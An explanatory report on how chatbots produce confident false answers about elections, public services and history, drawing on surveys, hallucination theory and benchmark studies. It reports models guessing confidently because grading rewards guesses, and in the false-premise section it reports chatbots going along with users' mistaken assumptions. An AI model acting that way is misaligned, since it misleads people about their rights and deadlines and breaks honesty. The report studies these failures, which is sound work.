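# False Chatbot Answers about Government and History: How They Arise, Whom They Mislead and What Warnings Do

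## Using a chatbot as a reference work

A chatbot is a computer program that takes questions in ordinary language and writes replies. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. People use these programs to draft letters and write code, and also to look things up: when voter registration closes, whether a court has struck down a law, what a treaty required, who was mayor in 1911. A few years ago the same people would have opened an encyclopedia, gone to a government website or asked a librarian. Many of the chatbots' answers are right, but some are false, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one.

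### What the program does

A chatbot is built around a language model, which takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each "token", which may be a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a low one. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

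The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually came next would have received slightly higher probabilities. Whatever the model retains from an article on the Australian constitution is spread across those numbers. The program has no stored copy of the article to open and no label showing where a given fact came from.

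After this training, a language model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on examples of helpful replies and on ratings of its own replies. They also add software that keeps track of the conversation and puts the company's standing instructions before the user's words. Chatbots usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies.

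Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents for the model to use while it answers. The software turns the question into a web search, takes text from some of the results and gives it to the model along with the question. The reply often includes links. Search engines produce AI summaries in a similar way, but show them to readers who never chose to open a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) describes these summaries as short answers or overviews that search engines like Google and Bing provide separately from their traditional results. Google calls its version AI Overview and puts it at the top of the page.

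### Misinformation, hallucination and two kinds of confidence

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. When someone does, it is called disinformation. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although its training data, its sources or the world do not support it. An invented court case is the standard example.

Hallucination and misinformation overlap, but they are not the same. If a chatbot gives a filing fee and links to a page that never mentions one, the fee is a hallucination because the source does not support it, even if the figure happens to be correct. An answer about postal voting that leaves out the one exception that applies to the person asking will misinform them, even if every sentence is accurate and nothing is hallucinated.

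"Confident" can describe a statement's tone or a high chance of being right, and ordinary speech does not separate the two. "Registration closes on 5 October" is confident in tone, while "I think it may be early October" is not. Calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and the actual chance of being right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of such days. People who know a subject often sound more confident when they are more likely to be right, so their hesitation gives listeners some useful information. A chatbot can use the same assured tone for a fact that appears in ten thousand documents and for one that appears in none. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article on people who asked a chatbot for help with their ballots, reports that some experts worry users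 will not check answers that sound so authoritative.

### How it differs from older reference works

Encyclopedias contain mistakes, government websites go out of date and librarians mishear questions. A chatbot differs from these sources mostly in who is responsible for a mistake, who else can see it and whether anyone can correct it.

| | Who wrote it | Do all readers see the same text? | Can someone correct it for everyone? | Does it show where knowledge stops? |
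|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | Contributors and editors; on Wikipedia, volunteers whose edits stay on record | Yes, until the next edit or edition | Yes | Often: it lists sources, and a missing entry is plainly missing |
| Official web page | The office that runs the service or the election | Yes, until the office changes it | Yes | Partly: it covers one jurisdiction and usually gives a contact for the rest |
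| Librarian's reply | One person, usually working from a source the reader can also see | No | No, only for the person who asked | Usually: a librarian can report finding nothing and suggest where to ask next |
| Chatbot answer | A model, at the moment of asking; as a rule nobody reads it first | No | Only indirectly, by changing the model, its instructions or the pages it retrieves | Sometimes: the reply may admit doubt, or may fill the gap with invention |

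Who is responsible for a source's accuracy matters most for questions about government. The US election group States United argues in *AI and Elections* (2026) that voters should prefer their state's official election site because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. Changes therefore appear there first, and no other kind of source has the same legal duty to be accurate about that voter's jurisdiction. The group concedes that these sites vary in quality. It is wary of Wikipedia for election facts because anyone can edit an entry and readers cannot verify what the contributors know. That concern is fair for a filing deadline, but a Wikipedia entry at least has a public edit history, and a volunteer who spots a wrong date can fix it for every later reader.

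Readers also help to catch errors in a shared text. Thousands of people read the same official page, and some of them will complain if the polling hours are wrong. A chatbot's answer typically has one reader, who asked because they did not know. The form of the answer can also change from one day to the next. States United tested Google's AI answers to election questions in early 2026. Around 2 February, during the testing, a list of links began to replace the written summaries, which had averaged about 225 words. The summaries came back on several later days and then disappeared again, so two people who typed the same question that month could have seen different things.

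A chatbot is more like a librarian than an encyclopedia in that it takes a question as the person phrases it, allows follow-up questions and fits the reply to the case. This is a large part of its appeal. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, told the Times that using Claude was like talking over coffee with a political expert who had read all the research. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent about an hour on his ballot with Claude's help, compared with perhaps 20 hours the time before, and checked some of the links. Chris Johnson of Atlanta also found it easier, though he was "not sure that everything was correct". But a chatbot lacks the librarian's habit of stopping when there is no source. A librarian asked about a town's council election of 1911 may explain that the local newspaper for that year has not survived, whereas a chatbot can still produce a fluent paragraph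 on the election.

In the same article, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said that chatbots should be judged against what people would otherwise do, and few voters would spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier, he would have sent voters to an ordinary web search instead, but he is less sure now because chatbots have become more accurate.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

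The fullest recent US figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted between 17 and 23 February. When asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes, and 24% of all adults used one at least once a day. In August 2024, 33% said they had "ever used" a chatbot. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up could truthfully say yes to that older question, so the change in wording probably hides some of the growth.

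The most common chatbot use in the survey was "to search for information", reported by 86% of chatbot users, or 42% of all adults. Only 13% of adults used chatbots to get news. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults say they read AI summaries, which is more than use chatbots. When Pew asked in late August how often people come across such summaries, 77% said at least sometimes and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy notes that the rise could mean that the summaries have become more common, that people have started to notice them, or both.

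British figures are a little higher, though the questions were different. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025, and its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gave a figure of about two-thirds for adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact figure from that research, 64% in the last six months, and 81% for children aged 11 to 17. More than half of the children who used chatbots did so for homework or hobbies. Most British users of AI answers in search engines had not sought them out; their search services had started to include them, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025).

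"To search for information" covers looking up recipes and shoe sizes as well as constitutions. Oxford University's Reuters Institute used a narrower measure when it polled six countries, including Britain, in mid-2025. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 24% of people used AI weekly to get information of some kind, but only 11% used it weekly to answer factual questions, up from 6% a year earlier. The 11% figure is probably the closest anyone has come to counting the people who treat a chatbot as a reference work, though it is now well over a year old.

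Even fewer people use chatbots for civic information, and the estimates depend heavily on the question's wording. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to learn how to vote, and 10% to learn how to register. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults three weeks later, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

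AP-NORC's 21% and Pew's 8% measure different things. AP-NORC counted intentions along with use, and asked about "AI", which a respondent could take to include search summaries. Pew counted only people already using a chatbot, so its figure is the better measure of what people were doing in mid-October. A local news site gives Pew's breakdown of that group in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026): 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of U.S. adults, or roughly eight million people asking a chatbot how, where or whether they can vote. This estimate is rough because it rests on 427 respondents.

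All these figures leave out people who do not realize that they are consulting AI. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, limits its claim to voters who "knowingly" turn to chatbots, whose share it describes as small. Someone who types "where do I vote" into Google and reads the AI summary at the top may answer no to Pew's question in good faith. ISD adds that journalists, election officials and campaigns now use AI for research, so some chatbot answers reach the public through them. Use for history is even harder to measure, because Pew's list of purposes has no entry for history, public services or the law, and questions about them are counted only in the general total for searching.

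### What is different about government and history

Voter registration deadlines vary across the United States. Michigan lets people register on election day, while Pennsylvania closes registration about two weeks before. ISD points out that many election procedures also differ between counties and can change from one election to the next. A statement about voting can therefore be true in one place and false in another, or true last spring and false now, and readers can't tell this from the wording. The same applies to statements about benefit rules, court fees and any statute that a court may since have overturned.

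Mistakes on these subjects also tend to stay hidden, whereas bad computer code crashes and a bad recipe tastes wrong. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place finds out, though perhaps too late to reach the right one. But a person who reads that a past conviction bars them from voting, when in their state it does not, stays at home and never learns otherwise. Someone who wrongly concludes that they earn too much for a benefit does not apply, and no office tells them what they missed. A reader who picks up an invented clause of a treaty may never discover the mistake and can repeat it for decades.

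## Why a chatbot states false facts with confidence

Imagine that a state legislature passed a Drainage Districts Act in 1921. The house approved it by 61 votes to 34, and the governor signed it on 14 April. The only records of the vote are the house journal, which nobody has put online, and one local history. A century later, a reader asks a chatbot, with web search switched off, when the act became law and how the house voted. The chatbot gives the right year but the wrong date and vote count, replying that the governor signed the act on 22 March 1921 after the house passed it by 58 votes to 31.

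### From training text to a false sentence

A famous statute appears in thousands of places in the training text. Every mention of President Johnson signing the Civil Rights Act on 2 July 1964 adjusts the model's internal numbers in the same direction. The Drainage Districts Act appears once or not at all, but the model still learns general patterns from the many sentences about other statutes: governors sign most acts during a legislative session or soon after it, the winning vote total comes first, and the two totals cannot add up to more than the number of seats.

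When the reader asks about the Civil Rights Act, the model gives one date almost all the probability for the next words. For the drainage act, it spreads the probability over dozens of spring days, with perhaps 2% on each, and the program picks one anyway. The program then fills in the vote with plausible numbers, such as "58" for a house of about a hundred members and, after "58 votes to", a number in the thirties. The false date is now part of the text the model is continuing, so later sentences tend to agree with it. They may add that the act took effect ninety days later, in June.

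A model keeps generating likely words even when its training text did not contain the answer. It can produce "I don't know" only if training has made those words more likely than an answer such as a date, and passages about statutes seldom contain them.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible for a computer scientist but wrong. One chatbot placed the degree at Harvard and another at MIT, but Kalai earned it at Carnegie Mellon.

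### Why a model trained only on true text still errs

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that a language model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof concerns the base model, meaning the model before developers turn it into a chatbot.

The proof links writing text to judging it. Every plausible reply to a question is either valid or an error. The judging task is to label each reply as one or the other, in a set where half are valid replies from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this by labelling a reply "valid" if it gives that reply a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise.

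The labelling can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false output. If the model labels an error "valid", it has given that error a fair amount of probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it labels a true reply "error", it has given the truth too little probability. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and where wrong replies far outnumber right ones, most of it goes to wrong ones. This gives the bound:

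error rate ≥ 2 × (mislabelling rate) − (number of valid replies ÷ number of errors) − δ

The 2 is there because each kind of item makes up half the exercise. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to replies above the cut-off and those replies' share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down.

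The signing date of the drainage act can be used to check the bound. If the model has learned the year but not the day, and "I don't know" is not an option, each of the 365 days gets a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore labels everything "error", which is right for all the errors and wrong for all the truths, so its mislabelling rate is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a uniform guess over 365 days is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

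Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has to guess because its training text leaves them out. They base the estimate on the facts that appear exactly once in the text. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many are missing. It does not show that models forget what they have seen once, as people sometimes assume.

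The full theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink as the training text grows. They lower the 20% floor by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and by about 2 with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come very close to the floor.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem about facts seen once treats each fact as a random draw, independent of the others. This fits birthdays better than statutes, because legislatures meet on set calendars and a bill that passed must have won its vote. Such patterns make a model's guesses better, but they rarely identify the exact date or vote count. The theorem also assumes that there is one way to write each fact and that people's questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where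 it fails. That seems right for reference questions, because people tend to look up facts they have not already read many times.

An earlier version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), assumed that statements absent from the training text were about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that extends those results, points out that one of the bounds becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. A further assumption about probabilities removes the problem. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that it must do so at a particular rate.

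The more serious limitation is that the floor applies to calibrated base models, and people who consult a chatbot are not using a base model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else. Headlines saying that mathematics makes hallucination inevitable therefore overstate the theorem, since developers can train a chatbot to decline to answer.

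Chatbots also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. A legend about a founding father may appear in thousands of training documents, and a model can repeat it because it is so common. Some errors come from the model's design. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while a related model that writes out its working before answering spelled the word and found one. For government and history, repeated falsehoods probably matter more than spelling mistakes, and counting rare facts does not account for these falsehoods.

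### Why guessing pays

Developers can train a chatbot to say "I don't know", yet many chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that summarizes the paper, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that admits it doesn't know.

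A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, which beats "I don't know" when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.) If the model's best guess at the vote on the drainage act has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns an average of 0.05 points with no penalty but loses 2.8 with a penalty of 3.

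A wrong answer can also harm the reader who acts on it, and no benchmark measures that harm. It might be close to zero for someone settling a bet and large for someone citing the statute in a court filing. One confidence threshold cannot suit both, so Kalai and colleagues propose including the threshold in each test's instructions, as some school examinations do. For example, a model could be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because each mistake loses 3 points. A good model would then adjust its behaviour to the threshold.

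"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with made-up facts.

This half of the argument has less support than the half about base models. It is almost trivially true that guessing beats abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. But whether benchmark scores make real chatbots guess depends on how companies train them, and Kalai and colleagues do not test this by changing the grading and measuring the result. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says that they set the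 wrong incentives.

### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, launched by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in November 2025, measures guessing directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and the humanities and social sciences. The questions are designed to have short, exact answers that only an expert would know. Models answer from memory, without search, and are told to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

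Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives an incorrect answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% in November for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Its late-October announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

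Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. The share of all its answers that are wrong is this rate multiplied by the share of questions it misses. If Astra answers 70% of the questions correctly, it misses 30 in every 100. It gives a wrong answer to 59% of those, or about 18, and declines or is partly right on the other 12. If its accuracy were 60%, about 24 answers in 100 would be wrong.

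The firm has published enough data on some models to do this without assuming an accuracy rate. The last two columns below are calculations from its figures. "Definite answers" excludes refusals and partly correct replies.

| Model and test version | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate (share of misses) | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Share of definite answers that are right |
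|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (original, 2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (original, 2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra (original, September 2026) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (original, September 2026) | 50% | 15% | 8% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 87% |

The 2025 rows come from Jackson and colleagues, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra and Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes a revised test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, which is why Argon's rate can be 15% in September and 4% a month later.

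Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it misses, but it misses so few that only about 12% of its answers are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku is much less likely to guess on a question it misses, but it gets so few questions right that most of its definite answers are wrong. The share of all answers that are wrong is therefore the better guide for an ordinary question. But the model will probably miss a question about the Drainage Districts Act, so the hallucination rate, which is the share of missed questions on which it guesses, is closer to the risk of a false answer.

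These rates matter to the argument about incentives because they show how much guessing can change from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Argon's low rate came with some loss of accuracy. It answered 50% of the questions correctly, 5 percentage points less than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as one would expect if a cautious model gives up some lucky or half-remembered answers. The rate can also depend on a model's settings. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, where the model does more work before answering, and 4% at medium effort.

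At least one ranking now rewards models for not guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of a model's overall score on accuracy on this test and another 5% on a low hallucination rate.

The test's expert questions cover more obscure things than most people ask about, so most people will meet fewer errors than the test found. But models in the test were told that no answer is better than a wrong one. Few people give a chatbot that instruction, and without it a model may well guess more.

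### Why the wording gives so little away

A model's probabilities contain information about whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities closely matched how often it was right, before the later stages of training, but much less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards replies that score well. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity can help predict whether its answer is correct.

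A chatbot's wording shows little of its uncertainty. People who wrote about statutes had usually looked them up, so they wrote "the governor signed the act on 14 April" and not "probably in the spring". A model learns this exact style from its training text and can use it even for a statute that the text never mentioned. Its wording therefore reflects the kind of sentence it is producing more than the evidence for the claim. Grading answers only as right or wrong also encourages false precision, because a guess of "September 30" can earn a point, while "sometime in autumn" earns none even when it is the honest answer.

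Precise details can therefore mislead readers. When a person gives an exact vote count, it suggests that they have seen the record, but a language model can produce "58 to 31" as easily as "a comfortable majority". Asking the question again in a new conversation is sometimes more informative than studying the wording. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, it is guessing. This check fails when the model has learned a popular error, because it will give the same wrong answer each time.

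Developers can train chatbots to express doubt, but it is hard to make them do so naturally. Kalai and colleagues, for example, imagine a model saying that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Whether readers pay attention to such doubt depends on where it appears and how it is phrased.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can also assume something false. Suppose the reader asks why the legislature repealed the Drainage Districts Act in 1934, when it never did. In the training text, questions of this form are almost always followed by reasons, and the model can easily produce typical ones, such as cost, a court challenge or a newer statute. Any reason it gives will be wrong, so the only good reply is to contradict the user. But chatbots have a well-documented tendency to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

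*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots, with web search switched on, on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the news. The questions were asked from 9 to 22 February 2026 and came from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these well-formed questions, with 95.6% correct, and the older GPT-4o mini did worst, with 69.0%.

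The researchers then altered one fact in each of a set of English questions, added "insufficient information to answer" to the options, and put 100 of the altered questions to four of the chatbots. One altered question asked who made up the group of six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One of the options repeated the BBC article's description of the nine people who died, so it listed nine people for a group of six.

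| Chatbot | Correct on well-formed questions, six languages | Correct on false-premise questions, English | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

The first column covers all six languages, so it is an imperfect baseline. But the four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed English questions from the same period as the altered ones, so accuracy did fall on the altered questions. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and its score of 19% is barely better than picking one of the six options at random.

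Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% of the altered facts in its reasoning but often still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 spotted fewer, but its searches often found the correct facts anyway. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, notes that people do ask questions with false premises, because they misremember names and conflate events. A chatbot that points out the mistake is useful to them even if its final answer is wrong, as long as it does so in the reply and not only in its reasoning.

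The size of the drop is less certain than its existence. Suzgun and colleagues made the alterations subtle on purpose, and they describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday use. Four chatbots are too few to establish how noticing and answering are related, and the companies have since replaced all four with newer models. The multiple-choice format also distorts the results. It offers the chatbot a tempting wrong answer, while a free reply would leave room to correct the question. However, it makes well-formed questions easier. In a one-day comparison, the six chatbots averaged 87% with options and about 71% when they had to write the answer themselves.

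## What web search corrects and what it leaves wrong

Web search can correct many errors that a model makes when it guesses from memory, as the chatbots' high scores on same-day BBC news showed. But a chatbot can only use pages that exist and that its search service finds. Search worked less well in Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues blame the search systems rather than the models.

### From question to cited answer

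Suppose someone in Australia asks a chatbot how to get a national police check. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission oversees these checks but, according to its website, does not take applications from individuals. People have to apply through a police agency or an organization the commission has accredited.

The model may reply at once, without searching, if the question resembles one it can answer from memory. Otherwise it writes a query, such as "national police check Australia how to apply", which the software sends to a search service. The results might include the commission's page, the sites of several state police forces and some private companies that sell checks. After reading some of these pages, the model can search again in different words, or write its answer and attach links.

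The model can make an error at any of these steps. If it answers from memory, it may send the person straight to the commission, because many government services take applications directly. If it searches, it may find only the page of a private company that has little reason to mention the police, or it may find the commission's page and still give the wrong advice. An answer with links can still be wrong, because a model can attach a real link to a sentence that the page does not support.

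### How well search works for official information

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, asked ten models with web search the police-check question and 4,096 others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions from 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, and two researchers checked every question against its page. The pages are split evenly among federal, state or provincial, and local government, and cover public safety, economic affairs, health and social benefits. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scores only if it picks exactly the right set. A model that chose the police but missed the accredited organizations would get no credit.

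Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models, got 78.3% of the questions right, and the average across all ten was about 61%. On a sample of 150 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3%, while five people with a search engine averaged 92.7%. These five were volunteers from the researchers' personal networks and had unlimited time. Their score is a fair estimate of what a careful person can do, but someone looking up a fee on a phone in a hurry would probably do worse.

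Having web search available raised scores by an average of 10 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. The table shows six of the ten models. The search-off scores for the Gemini and GPT models were calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Score with search available | Score with search off | Share of questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 73.2% | 62% |
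| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 60.4% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 55.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 66.5% | 14% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 32.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 42.7% | almost 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well without search as the second-best model did with it. Mistral Large 3 gained the most from search and had the lowest score without it. Gemini 3 Flash rarely searched and scored slightly lower with the tool available than without it.

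How a model searches also matters. Liu and colleagues tried a simpler method in which the software searched once, using the exact words of the question, and gave the model the top three results. Scores were less than 1 point higher than when models answered from memory. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the model write its own queries, try again and read more pages.

Average scores fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones, although the models searched more often on local questions. GPT-5.2 Chat, for example, searched on 19% of federal questions and 81% of local ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that local information is scarce in training text, which would explain the extra searching and part of the fall in scores. Local pages also seem harder to find or use, because Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question at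 every level and still scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones. The GPT models' scores fell much less, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on local questions than on federal ones.

These scores are not error rates for any chatbot that people use, because all ten models searched through one outside provider, Exa, with at most three rounds of queries and ten pages. ChatGPT and Gemini have their own search systems. The strict marking lowers the scores, but the multiple-choice format probably raises them, as it did in the BBC news test. All the pages were in English, and the companies have since released newer models.

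### Where the wrong answers came from

Liu and colleagues also traced each wrong answer to a stage of the process. They asked the model the question again with search switched off, but gave it the official page the question came from. If it still answered wrongly, they attributed the error to misunderstanding the page. If it now answered correctly, they checked the log of the first attempt to see whether the model had searched and, if so, whether it had retrieved that page.

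| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The model did not search | 34.5% |
| It searched but did not retrieve the right page | 37.6% |
| It retrieved the right page but answered wrongly | roughly 23–26% |
| It answered wrongly even when given only the right page | 2.3–4.8%, depending on the model |

The first two shares are averages over the ten models, and the third is the remainder. So in about 72% of failures, the model could have answered from the right page but did not retrieve it.

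Telling a model to search every time would not necessarily prevent a third of its errors, because a model that skipped the search might have failed to find the page anyway. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on nearly every question, and in nearly half of its failures it retrieved the right page but still answered wrongly. The second category is also a little too broad. It includes every case where the model missed one particular page, though another official page may have stated the same rule.

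GPT-5.4 was asked when a child at secondary school can still qualify for Australia's Child Care Subsidy. It had the official page but misunderstood it. Under the rule on that page, the child must need supervision and must be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 correctly chose the option about disability, but it missed "13 or under" and picked "13–18 years and needs supervision". Its explanation then quoted the rule correctly, so a parent who read to the end would have found the right rule along with a wrong summary of it.

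Models probably misread official pages more often in ordinary use than the 2.3–4.8% rate suggests. In the rerun, the model had a single page, typically about 1,000 words long, and a question based on it. A real search returns several pages, some of which were never meant to answer the question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok had made this kind of mistake with a genuine Manchester City Council notice about a lease. Grok wrongly treated the notice as evidence that preparations for what became Number 10 North had begun before Andy Burnham won his seat in Parliament.

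### Outdated pages and former office-holders

A model can also answer wrongly when it retrieves an outdated page alongside the correct one. *HoH* (2025), which tested how outdated text affects models that retrieve documents, found that an outdated passage cut the performance of mainstream models by at least 20%, even when they also had the current one.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, includes several cases of outdated information. It is one of the largest international tests of chatbots on news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, using 14 languages between them, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Some broadcasters added local questions. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant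 issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

When Finnish and Dutch broadcasters asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died the month before. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general, and Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgium's justice minister, after all three had left office. When Portugal's broadcaster asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again only weeks earlier, in May 2025.

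Chatbots that search the web can still give outdated answers. Sometimes the model fails to use a current page that it cites. Gemini, for example, described a second Trump term as a possibility while linking to a White House page that showed it had already begun. Sometimes the page itself is old. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article that may have been accurate when it came out.

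A model can also combine reports from different dates. The EBU and BBC found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. News organizations update a death toll repeatedly, and the earlier figures stay online. A model can make the same mistake with official information when a government website still has last year's fee schedule next to this year's.

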